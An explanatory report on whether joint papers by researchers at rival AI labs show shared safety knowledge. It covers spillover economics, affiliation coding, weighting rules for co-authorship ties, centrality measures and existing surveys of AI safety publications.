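# Co-authorship between rival AI labs as a measure of shared safety knowledge

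## Knowledge spillovers, and why joint papers are read as evidence of them

Researchers at competing AI companies sometimes co-author papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many of them work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these papers are experimental and report new results that people from two or more organisations produced together. Others are position papers, which argue for a view or a research agenda without reporting new experiments.

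When employees of rival labs sign the same safety paper, the author list records who put their names to it, but it doesn't show whether either company learned something useful from the other. Readers often infer that knowledge has passed between the firms, which is natural because people who write together usually talk to each other. Economists and sociologists of science had worked out much of the difference between co-authorship and knowledge transfer well before there was an AI industry.

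### Spillovers and know-how

A knowledge spillover is knowledge that one firm produces and another firm uses without paying its full cost. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) excludes knowledge that leaks out after its originator has already profited from being first, because by then it has no value to the receiving firm. By the same reasoning, a lab that reads about a rival's testing method but already has a better one has received no spillover.

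Codified knowledge can be put into a paper, a dataset or a piece of software, and a stranger can learn it from there. Tacit knowledge is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career studying the difference, recalls an early type of gas laser that nobody managed to build from the published articles alone. The circuit diagram did not show that one wire had to be short. Builders who had visited a working laboratory kept it short by mounting a heavy capacitor on a metal frame close to the electrode, while those who had only the diagram reasonably put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work.

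A later case shows how long such a gap can last. A Moscow team had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, with a "quality factor" of up to 400 million. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement and got no higher than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow, but they still could not repeat the result. The Glasgow laboratory first recorded a value above 100 million after another visit in June 1999, and a member of its team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

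Collins separates several kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on. The first team may conceal tricks of the trade because it would rather keep them or because a journal has no room for them. It may also have knowledge it is unaware of, or knowledge it would gladly explain if it realised that newcomers needed telling. Concealment is probably more important between commercial rivals than it was between Moscow and Glasgow. It is less clear how far the other kinds carry over to AI research. Much of an AI experiment consists of code, which a second team can run without meeting the people who wrote it, but the judgement needed to choose the experiment or spot that a training run has gone wrong is harder to share in a file.

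### What the receiving firm has to bring

Knowledge can also reach a firm without having any effect there. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and Cohen and Levinthal argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm acquires it mostly as a by-product of its own research. On this view, research produces new results and also makes the firm better able to use other people's.

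If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is harder to digest. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on data from about 1,300 lines of business and found that it mostly held. Research spending responded more strongly to the relevance of basic sciences than to that of applied ones, with computer science an exception. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, firms even spent more on research where knowledge leaked more easily. This finding conflicts with the older view that leaks simply discourage research, though they warn that it is not a direct test of their model. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) had made the theoretical case a year earlier, showing that leaks within an industry may encourage research because firms do it partly to learn from competitors.

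A company's absorptive capacity depends on its employees' abilities and on how knowledge travels from the person who meets outsiders to the units that could use it. This second part is more troublesome for joint papers, because a safety researcher might spend six months working with a rival's team and learn a great deal while the group that trains the next model never hears of it. Cohen and Levinthal make a similar point about cooperative research in fast-moving fields, where the cost of joining a venture is only part of what a firm must spend to benefit from it.

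### A model of the leak

The standard economic model of cooperative research comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Firm i's cost of making one unit is

A − x_i − βx_j

where A is the cost without any research, x_i is the firm's own research effort, x_j is its rival's, and β (beta) is the share of the rival's research that leaks. Take A = 100 and let both efforts be 10. If β = 0.2, the firm saves 10 through its own work and 2 through its rival's, and its unit cost is 88. If β = 1, it saves 10 from each source and its unit cost is 80. (The model keeps β strictly below 1, so 80 is a limit.)

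The spillover also changes how much research the firms want to do. A unit of research by the rival lowers the rival's own cost by 1 and firm i's cost by β. When the two then compete over quantities, firm i's output changes with the rival's research in proportion to 2β − 1, so that research hurts firm i when β is below 0.5 and helps it when β is above 0.5. Firms that set their research budgets separately ignore the effect on each other's profits, while firms that set them jointly take it into account. Joint decisions therefore raise research when β is above 0.5 and reduce it when β is below 0.5.

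Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the price is 200 minus total output, A is again 100, and x units of research cost 2x². With β at 0.2, each firm does about 11.4 units of research when the two decide separately and 7.2 when they decide together. With β at 0.8, each does 7.6 units when they decide separately and 12.2 when they decide together.

So far β has stayed the same whether or not the firms cooperate, which is an odd assumption if firms cooperate to share what they know. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, credits Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) with clearing up the confusion. They distinguished an R&D cartel, whose members coordinate their research spending and need not exchange results, from a research joint venture, whose members set their own budgets and share everything they find. One can model the joint venture by raising β to 1. d'Aspremont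 and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, similarly say that β tends to be higher among firms that cooperate, and that it reaches 1 only with perfect communication and full use of the information, for example in integrated laboratories.

So two firms can cooperate without changing the spillover parameter β. Rival labs that agree in print on which safety problems deserve attention have coordinated to some extent, but they may have shared only what was already public. Sharing a laboratory, or code and unpublished results, is a different kind of cooperation, but either kind can lead to a paper with two company names on it.

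Even in a true joint venture, a firm may learn little from its rival. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, model absorptive capacity as the share of a rival's research that a firm can use. If β is 1 in the earlier example but the firm can use only a fifth of its rival's ten units, its unit cost is 100 − 10 − 2, or 88. That is the same cost as when the rival let only a fifth of its research leak and the firm absorbed all of it, so an outsider who saw only the cost could not tell whether the rival was secretive or the firm had failed to learn. Leahy and Neary also prove, under fairly mild conditions, that if absorption is difficult enough, society is better off when the firms do not cooperate, even if cooperation would mean sharing everything.

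### Reading the leak from its traces

Nobody can observe β directly, because calculating it requires knowing what the firm's costs would have been if its rival had done no research. β is even harder to measure for safety research, which lowers the chance or severity of a failure. When a failure does not happen, it is hard to tell whether anyone's research prevented it, let alone a competitor's.

Researchers therefore rely on traces that knowledge spillovers may leave, such as patent citations, staff moves between employers, and joint papers. Joint papers are practical to use because they are public and dated, and they usually name each author's employer. Anyone with a list of papers can use this information to record a co-authorship tie, which is a link between two organisations whose people signed the same paper.

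*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the original study of the laser builders, criticised sociologists who had mapped scientific communities from questionnaires, citations and published collaborations. Collins argued that these measures show only the flow of "articulated and therefore visible information" and miss know-how of the short-wire kind. They can also miss the contacts that matter most. Here Collins drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had argued that the only link between two groups tends to be a weak one, such as an acquaintance whom neither side would think to mention. Two engineers at rival labs who used to share an office may pass on more over dinner than thirty co-authors do in a shared document, but a count of joint papers would not include that exchange. Such a count can therefore miss shared knowledge as well as include ties through which none was shared.

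### Why safety may be different, and why it may not

One can reasonably argue that labs should share safety knowledge more freely than knowledge of how to make models more capable. In the cost model, a leak hurts the firm that did the research because it makes a competitor more efficient. But a serious accident at any lab could bring regulation or public hostility down on all of them, and a bad enough one would harm people everywhere, so a lab benefits when its rivals become safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that collaboration gives each lab a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Labs that tell each other about incidents and near-misses can avoid repeating them, and labs that exchange methods can avoid duplicating work. On this account, much safety work is pre-competitive research, which rival firms share because it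 helps all of them and does not determine which of them wins a customer. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected such generic research to leak more anyway, since a firm finds it harder to keep the benefits to itself. Felstead argues from incentives, however, and does not measure how much labs actually share.

Safety methods can also improve products. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Their aim was to get systems to do what people want, but the technique also made chatbots far more useful to paying customers. A lab that explains how to make a model follow instructions reliably has therefore helped its rival to sell one. Atallah (2004), in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, models firms that do both joint and private research, and finds that the information they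 share for the joint work also helps their private work. A company that foresees this has a reason to hold back even from a project it believes in.

The labs' own conduct fits a mixture of the two arguments. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation, which is more cooperation than most competitors engage in. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it concentrated on models the companies had already released, possibly for fear of antitrust law. Willingness to share probably varies by subject. For example, labs may be more open about tests for dangerous abilities than about training methods that also make a model more pleasant to use. If so, there is no single β for safety research, and a joint paper on one subject is weak evidence about sharing on another.

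### Three readings of a joint paper

A paper signed by people from rival labs may record joint research. On this reading, the authors worked together closely enough for each side to learn things it could not have learned from the other's publications, and they took at least some of that knowledge back to their employers. If so, there should be shared experiments or code behind the paper, and perhaps a later change in what one of the companies does. This kind of learning is more likely with a joint experimental paper, though people can also learn from a long argument over a position paper.

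The paper may instead be a signal, something an actor does to show outsiders what it is like. A signal is credible only if it would be harder for an insincere actor to send. A company can let its staff sign a warning about AI risks to show the public and its own recruits that it takes the risks seriously. But giving permission is easy, and hardly any harder for a careless company than for a careful one, so the signal is a poor one. Papers of this kind would tend to have many signatories, make general recommendations, and contain little that any of the companies had kept private.

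The tie may also result from people changing jobs. Suppose a researcher does most of the work for a paper at one lab, moves to a competitor, and lists the new employer when the paper comes out. The paper now links two companies that never worked together. Knowledge may well have passed from the first to the second, perhaps a good deal of it, since the researcher brings unpublished know-how. But it passed because the researcher changed jobs, and would have done so without the paper.

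## How joint papers are turned into numbers

To measure cooperation between labs by their joint papers, a researcher has to decide which organisation each author belongs to, which papers are about safety, how much each joint paper counts, and how to combine the results into a network. These choices can reverse the result. For the same three papers, the tie between Google and OpenAI grows nearly threefold between 2016 and 2025 under one reasonable rule and shrinks by about four fifths under another.

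### From a name to an organisation

Title pages usually name each author's employer, but databases of papers often omit it. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the usual databases missed or misrecorded papers from two leading AI conferences, so they extracted the affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers. They got 25,581 different entries because authors write the same university's name in many ways, with or without a department or street address. Software matched 22,408 of these entries to 2,648 institutions in a public registry of research organisations. When automatic methods disagreed about whether an institution was academic or commercial, four people looked it up, which took about 35 hours.

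Publication databases can have large gaps for the companies this report covers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, a large open database of publications, and found that it held no papers from Anthropic. They added Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have shown no co-authorship ties for Anthropic.

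Some title pages are ambiguous even to a careful human reader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), lists two authors at OpenAI, three at DeepMind, and a sixth, Tom Brown, with a personal email address and no employer. The DeepMind authors have Google email addresses, so software that goes by email domain would assign them to Google. The person compiling the data must either leave Brown out or find out where Brown was working.

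Some authors list two organisations. Among the 41 authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), Owain Evans lists the research group Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley, while Yoshua Bengio lists the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single organisation, and prefer one of the eleven companies and universities they are studying. Under their rule, Evans would be assigned to Berkeley, and his link to Truthful AI would not be counted. One could instead count him as half an author for each organisation, or credit both in full. With either method, one person can create a tie between two organisations without a co-author, and an author with posts at two rival labs would link them in the same way.

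Listed affiliations can also credit the wrong institution. Many newcomers to AI safety do their first research in fellowship programmes, with mentors from labs and universities. If the fellows list their graduate school as their affiliation, the university gets credit for work done elsewhere. This problem came up in the discussion of *What holds AI safety together?*, a study in which social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students accepted that it might partly explain why universities were so prominent in their network, and said they would check how common it was.

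### Which papers are safety papers

Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "alignment", "robustness" or "evaluation", then used a language model to judge whether each paper was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. A paper from OpenAlex could enter the original 9,439 only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "foundation model". *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), has authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and is the kind of paper people have in mind when they talk about labs cooperating on safety. Its title and abstract contain none of the search terms, so it could have entered the dataset only through the lists from company websites.

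Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics, again with keywords and a language model. They left out preprints, which are posted online without peer review, partly because the same work may also appear at a conference and be counted twice. That was sensible for comparing two research communities, but a study of rival labs that did the same would miss position papers that appear only as preprints.

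For the 200-paper study, by contrast, the students chose papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their choices against reading lists, to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. A paper written by several famous labs is probably more likely to enter a canon than a routine paper from one of them, so this collection may exaggerate how often labs write together. Several readers asked for a much larger collection, and the students agreed this would be an important check.

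One can also select papers by who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends its collection of safety papers with work from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors. Selecting by author avoids the trouble with keywords, but an organisation outside the list can appear only when it publishes with someone on the list, so the listed organisations will tend to be at the centre of the resulting network.

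### Credit for papers and weights for ties

Full counting gives every organisation on a paper one credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the organisations by their share of the authors. The 2025 paper has 41 authors, of whom 11 work for Google DeepMind and 6 for OpenAI. Full counting gives each company 1, while fractional counting gives Google DeepMind 0.27 and OpenAI 0.15. When Strauss and colleagues switched to fractional counting, the number of corporate safety papers in their dataset fell from 383 to the equivalent of 255.

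These credits measure how much an organisation publishes. The simplest way to measure the tie between two organisations is to add 1 for every paper they share, which is the network version of full counting. This method gives far more weight to papers involving many organisations, since a paper from two organisations creates one tie and a paper from 17 creates 136.

Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, showed how far full counting can distort a map of collaboration. They counted the links between 750 universities in 1.28 million papers. Only 702 of the papers, or 0.05%, had authors from more than 20 of the universities, but they produced 62% of the links. With full counting, national borders seemed to matter little to who worked with whom. When the researchers removed the 702 papers, or switched to fractional counting, the universities separated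 largely by country.

Their fractional rule is equivalent to one that the physicist Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, had proposed for individual scientists. On a paper with n authors, each pair of authors gets a weight of

1/(n − 1)

Newman reasoned that a scientist with n − 1 co-authors on a paper has to divide time among them, and that an equal split is the obvious first guess. Each pair of authors on the paper therefore gets a weight of 1/(n − 1), and a pair's weights from different papers are added together. Two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors, have a tie of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.83. Each author's ties from any one joint paper sum to 1, however many authors it has.

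The 200-paper study describes its weight for pairs of authors as "Newman's weighting", but its formula, 1/√(n − 1), is a different rule that favours papers with many authors. Under this formula, an author's ties from one paper sum to √(n − 1), which is about 2.2 for a paper with six authors and 6.3 for one with 41. The square root may be a slip in the write-up. If the students did use it, people who sign papers with very long author lists have stronger ties in their network than Newman's rule would give them.

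For ties between institutions the students use another formula:

ln(1 + A × B)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and A and B are the numbers of authors from the two institutions. A × B is the number of pairs with one person from each side, which the students treat as points of contact. Ten authors split five and five make 25 pairs and a weight of 3.26, while a nine-and-one split makes 9 pairs and a weight of 2.30. The logarithm keeps big teams from dominating completely. The formula leaves out authors from other institutions, so two labs with five authors each get the same weight whether they wrote the paper alone or with a hundred others.

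### Google and OpenAI in three papers

The title pages of three well-known papers are enough to compare the rules. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), has three authors from Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups, and one from OpenAI. The other two papers are by Shevlane and colleagues (2023) and Korbak and colleagues (2025). All three mainly set out problems or recommendations.

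One can apply an author-level rule to companies by adding up the weights of all pairs with one author from Google and one from OpenAI. In 2016 there are three such pairs, all on one paper with six authors. Each pair therefore has a weight of 1/5, and the tie between the two companies is 0.6.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6 | 21 | 41 |
| Organisations | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Google and OpenAI authors | 3 and 1 | 10 and 2 | 11 and 6 |
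| Google–OpenAI pairs | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newman, 1/(n − 1) per pair | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Square root, 1/√(n − 1) per pair | 1.34 | 4.47 | 10.44 |
| ln(1 + A × B) | 1.39 | 3.04 | 4.20 |
| 1/(organisations − 1) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Every weighted rule based on pairs of authors makes the 41-author paper the strongest tie, even Newman's rule, which he designed to discount large collaborations. His rule limits how much any one person gains from a long author list, but a company still gains with every employee it adds. If every organisation on a paper doubles its number of authors, the number of Google–OpenAI pairs quadruples while the weight of each pair roughly halves, so the tie between the two companies about doubles.

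The last row reverses the order because it treats organisations as the units from the start, as Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues did with universities, and divides each organisation's attention among the others on the paper. By this measure the 2016 paper is the strongest tie because only four organisations signed it. (Counting one organisation for each author would lower the totals for 2023 and 2025 a little without changing the order.) Both approaches are defensible. If knowledge passes between individuals, more pairs offer more chances for it to pass, but if a company can attend to only so many partners at once, a paper with 16 other organisations is a weak link to any one of them.

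Counting pairs tends to overstate contact, however. Newman points out that a physics paper with 1,000 authors has 499,500 possible pairs of acquaintances, and that it is unlikely they all know each other. The 2025 paper has 820 possible pairs. The 66 between Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from multiplying 11 authors at one lab by 6 at the other, whether or not any of those people exchanged a message.

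None of the formulas depends on what a paper contains. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues reports experiments in which people's judgements trained AI systems, and the only employers it names are OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google owned. It has six pairs of co-authors with one member from each company. Newman's rule gives it 1.2 and the logarithm gives 1.95. Both scores are lower than the 2025 position paper's, although a joint experiment seems more likely to require people to share working methods. The organisation-level rule gives it 1, the highest score of the four papers, but only because it lists so few organisations, and an opinion piece from two labs would score the same.

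The result for 2017 also depends on how Brown, who has no employer listed on the title page, is coded. If Brown were coded as an OpenAI author, the paper would have nine pairs instead of six. Newman's rule would then give it 1.8, more than the 2025 paper's 1.65, and it would replace the 2025 paper as the closest collaboration between the two companies.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

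The comparison so far has treated Google as one company, which is a choice. In April 2023 Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind in a new unit, as Google DeepMind (2023) announced. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), but the two groups worked separately. The Next Web reported that they had developed an internal rivalry.

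Coding affiliations as they appear on the title page gives OpenAI one tie with Google Brain, one with DeepMind and two with Google DeepMind across the four papers. Coding by parent company gives it four ties with Google. Because Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023, a paper their staff wrote together in 2022 counts as a tie between two organisations, while a paper by the same people in 2024 counts as internal work. A chart of outside ties could therefore show a fall in 2023 even if nobody changed collaborators.

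Strauss and colleagues avoid the break by treating Google and DeepMind as one from 2020 to 2025. This is the better choice for studying rival companies, because Google could make its two groups share what they knew long before it merged them. Someone studying how know-how passes between separate teams might prefer to count them separately until 2023, because two groups with a common owner can still keep their methods from each other.

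### From ties to centrality

Once the ties have weights, one can draw a network with organisations as points and ties as lines, and measure how central each organisation is. *What holds AI safety together?* uses betweenness centrality for people and eigenvector centrality for institutions.

A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people in the network that pass through them. Suppose staff at OpenAI and Anthropic never write together, but both write with the same professor at Berkeley. The shortest path between the two labs runs through that professor, whose betweenness rises. If a second professor lies on an equally short path, each gets half the credit. Newman sees people with high betweenness as controlling the flow of information between others. This is plausible for academic physics but less certain for rival companies, because the professor may have promised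 both labs to keep their work confidential.

The choice of weights can affect these paths. Newman defines distance as the inverse of weight, so a pair with twice the weight is half as far apart. Any rule that gives large papers more weight therefore shortens the distances between the people who sign them, and also the paths that run through those people.

Eigenvector centrality gives an organisation a high score if it has strong ties to other organisations with high scores. Because the scores depend on each other, a computer calculates them by repetition. It starts by giving every organisation the same score, then replaces each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, each multiplied by the strength of the tie. It rescales the results and repeats until they settle. Papers written inside one lab don't count, so a company can publish the most safety research and still rank low. A small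 organisation with a single author on the 2025 paper gains 16 neighbours at once, including several of the largest labs.

### How many ties would chance produce?

Two labs that each publish a great deal will share some papers for that reason alone. Neal (2022) makes this point about prolific authors in *backbone*, and adds that it is hardly noteworthy for two people to appear on the same very long author list. The number of joint papers therefore means little unless we know how many to expect.

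*A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping* (Van Eck, Waltman and colleagues, 2010) corrects for size by dividing the number of times two items occur together by the product of their totals. The result is proportional to the observed number of joint occurrences divided by the number expected by chance. For example, suppose a collection holds 200 safety papers, with one lab on 40 of them and a second lab on 30. If the labs' names were distributed at random, they would appear together on 40 × 30/200, or 6, papers on average. Three joint papers would be half that number. For two small groups with 10 and 8 papers, the expected number is 0.4, so three joint papers would be more than seven times as many as expected.

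But companies write much of their research alone, so the labs' names do not fall on papers at random. Suppose that only 50 of the 200 papers involve more than one organisation, and that each of the two large labs is on 10 of these. We would then expect 10 × 10/50, or 2, joint papers by chance, so the actual three is 50% more than expected. Across all 200 papers, the two labs write together less than their size would suggest, but they may favour each other when they work with outsiders.

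More elaborate methods generate thousands of random networks or calculate the probabilities directly. The method Neal demonstrates keeps each author's number of papers and each paper's number of authors the same as in the real data, on average. It retains a tie only if the tie is stronger than in almost all of the random versions. One can apply the method to labs by replacing authors with organisations. Roytburg and Miller tested the divide between safety and ethics researchers by shuffling the labels on people and, separately, by rewiring the links while keeping each person's number of links fixed. For labs, one could shuffle researchers' employers in the same way.

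A random network can also contain impossible ties. *Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction* (2023) extends the method to forbid them, giving the example of an author, who cannot have written a paper before being born. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not have co-authored the 2016 paper, and a baseline that allows this will include impossible ties among those expected by chance.

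Small numbers remain a problem for all of these methods. In the invented example with 50 papers, two joint papers would be expected by chance, but three or more would still occur by chance about 31% of the time.

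## What surveys of AI safety papers show about ties between labs

Several groups have surveyed who writes AI safety papers. Two of them remark on how little the largest AI companies publish with outsiders, but they are mostly discussing ties with universities. Only one survey counted how often papers from one lab also listed another lab, and it dates from 2020, before Anthropic existed.

### Many papers, low centrality

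*What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, and the study calls them "surprisingly insular".

A low rank with a high output suggests many of the labs' papers had no outside authors. It could also mean the labs' partners were small organisations with few ties of their own. The students don't report how many papers each lab wrote alone, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

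The ranking is also mild evidence that the three biggest producers did not often write papers together, since doing so would have raised their scores. But eigenvector centrality gives the highest scores to the most tightly connected part of a network, so three labs that wrote mainly with one another could still score below a larger cluster of universities.

The students also found that 95.6% of the institutions belong to a single connected network with an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity is 1 when organisations only write with others of their own type, and close to 0 when type makes no difference. From this the students infer that AI safety is a "trading zone", where companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence. They also credit a small group of researchers with several affiliations for holding the network together.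 Labs could still be insular, because assortativity describes only the ties that exist. A lab could write nine tenths of its papers alone and hardly affect the figure if it divided the rest evenly between co-authors at companies, universities and non-profits.

One of the readers who wanted a larger collection pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for newcomers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellowships may have made universities look more central than they are, so the students said they would look for a way to show how many authors with several affiliations were mentors. They had considered choosing papers by fixed criteria, but worried that keywords would misrepresent such a varied field.

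A larger sample might also make the labs look less insular. When a graduate student writes a fellowship paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, the paper links the lab to the student's university. A sample that omits such papers undercounts the labs' outside collaborations.

Another reader proposed adding citations, noting that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The students replied that citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship, and that they had found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age. Citations would also measure something different, since a lab can cite a rival's paper without speaking to its authors.

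### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues studied five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities, but only in a footnote and without a number.

The drop from 383 corporate safety papers to 255 under fractional counting implies that about a third of the authorship belonged to people who worked elsewhere. The outside share is about 45% for the universities' safety papers and about 41% for the companies' other papers on generative AI. So the companies appear to do more of their safety research in-house than universities do, and more than they do in the rest of their generative AI work. If the papers collected from company websites lack details of outside co-authors, the true outside share for the companies'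 papers is higher.

Even so, a third is a substantial outside contribution. It is consistent with the footnote because many of the outside authors may have worked at institutions other than the six universities. A paper that Anthropic wrote with Oxford or a non-profit would not count as co-authorship between the two groups.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found a similar divide across AI research as a whole. They collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and compared the amount of collaboration between universities and industry with what they would expect if authors mixed at random. The actual amount was well below that baseline in every major subfield. But the baseline is high because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so collaboration between two universities in the same city would probably fall below it too.

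Roytburg and Miller measured insularity between research fields rather than between companies. In the 6,442 conference papers they surveyed, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias. They based this figure on the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had at least two papers. They ignored employers, so two safety researchers at Google count the same as one at Google and one at OpenAI. The 83.1% therefore doesn't show how closely companies guard their research.

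One of Roytburg and Miller's checks would still be useful in a study of labs. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which they take as a sign that the two fields depend on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors who would link almost any two groups. Researchers who found that a handful of people connected Anthropic to OpenAI would have to rule out the same explanation.

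### Papers signed by two labs

Of the surveys, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looks most directly at frontier labs. Delaney, Guest and Williams wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to find topics that the companies neglect, so that other funders could support them. They classified 31 papers as work on making better use of human feedback and 19 as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally. They found none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

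A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The published results do not show how many of the 80 papers came from more than one lab. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), which Delaney and colleagues discuss in their section on safety evaluations, meets the criteria and has authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attributing it only to Google DeepMind, its first author's employer, would leave out the other two labs. The criteria also exclude a paper with a first author at a university and later authors from two rival labs, unless one of the labs posted it on its website.

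*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) comes closer to counting ties between labs. It covers about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI, that work at least partly on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. A grid shows what fraction of its papers each organisation shared with each of the others, with separate fractions for technical work and for subjects such as governance and forecasting.

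Such fractions depend on which lab's papers form the total. If two labs share five papers, and one has published 50 and the other ten, the shared papers make up 10% of the first lab's work and half of the second's. Riedel and Deibel also linked a paper to an organisation if the paper acknowledged funding from it, so two organisations could be linked to the same paper because one had paid for the other's research.

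Another problem is that the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* probably exaggerates how often outsiders write with labs. Riedel and Deibel found papers mainly by asking safety organisations for lists and checking review articles, so they were more likely to miss independent researchers. A commenter on the database compared two papers from the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but omitted the other, which had four times as many citations.

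No one appears to have published a newer count of safety papers shared by pairs of frontier labs.

### Gaps in the records

The two surveys are not fully independent. OpenAlex was missing Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues partly reused the lists of Anthropic and OpenAI papers that Delaney and colleagues had compiled. A paper missing from those lists could be missing from both surveys.

The lists also cover companies inconsistently. A commenter on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post about the survey, reported that the survey had missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. The survey team explained that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. The team had also let each company decide what counted as a paper. They included Anthropic's "Circuits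 Updates", collections of short research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, though Google DeepMind might have used a stricter standard.

Surveys can miss even famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that for OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, they had only an earlier version without citation data. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website.

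Incomplete lists can also make labs look more collaborative than they are. Suppose two labs each post a random half of their papers on their websites. Someone who combines the two lists will find half the papers each lab wrote alone but three quarters of those they wrote together, because a joint paper has two chances to appear.

Some cooperation never produces a joint paper. Felstead describes an information-sharing arrangement, announced in March 2025, among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies have published very little about how it works. If they use it to exchange serious warnings about their models, they may be sharing more useful knowledge there than in any joint paper.

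### How insular are the labs?

The surveys suggest that the biggest labs publish a lot of safety research, much of it in-house, and are less central to the co-authorship network than their output would predict. The evidence is strongest on their ties with large American universities. It is much weaker on their ties with each other, since a lab that rarely writes with universities could still write often with competitors, or the reverse. The surveys also do not show whether the labs have become more or less insular over time.

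Public sources allow a better count. The count could start with the 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, whose data are open, and add newer work from the labs' websites and preprint servers. It should include every paper with a lab employee anywhere in the author list. Searching by researchers' names would also catch papers that neither lab posted.

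The next step is to find each author's employer. Maganur and Kejriwal looked papers up in OpenAlex first and used the web version of the preprint when OpenAlex had no record. For frontier labs it would be safer to start with the preprint, given how OpenAlex handled Anthropic. They then used a language model to sort papers into academic, industrial and mixed. Three models sorted between 86% and 91% of 100 hand-checked records correctly. Looking for half a dozen company names is easier, but mistakes would distort the count more because joint papers are rare. If 20 papers in a collection of 2,000 came from two labs, wrongly marking 1% of the others would roughly double the count. Someone should therefore read the title page of every apparent joint paper, which would take a day or two at most.

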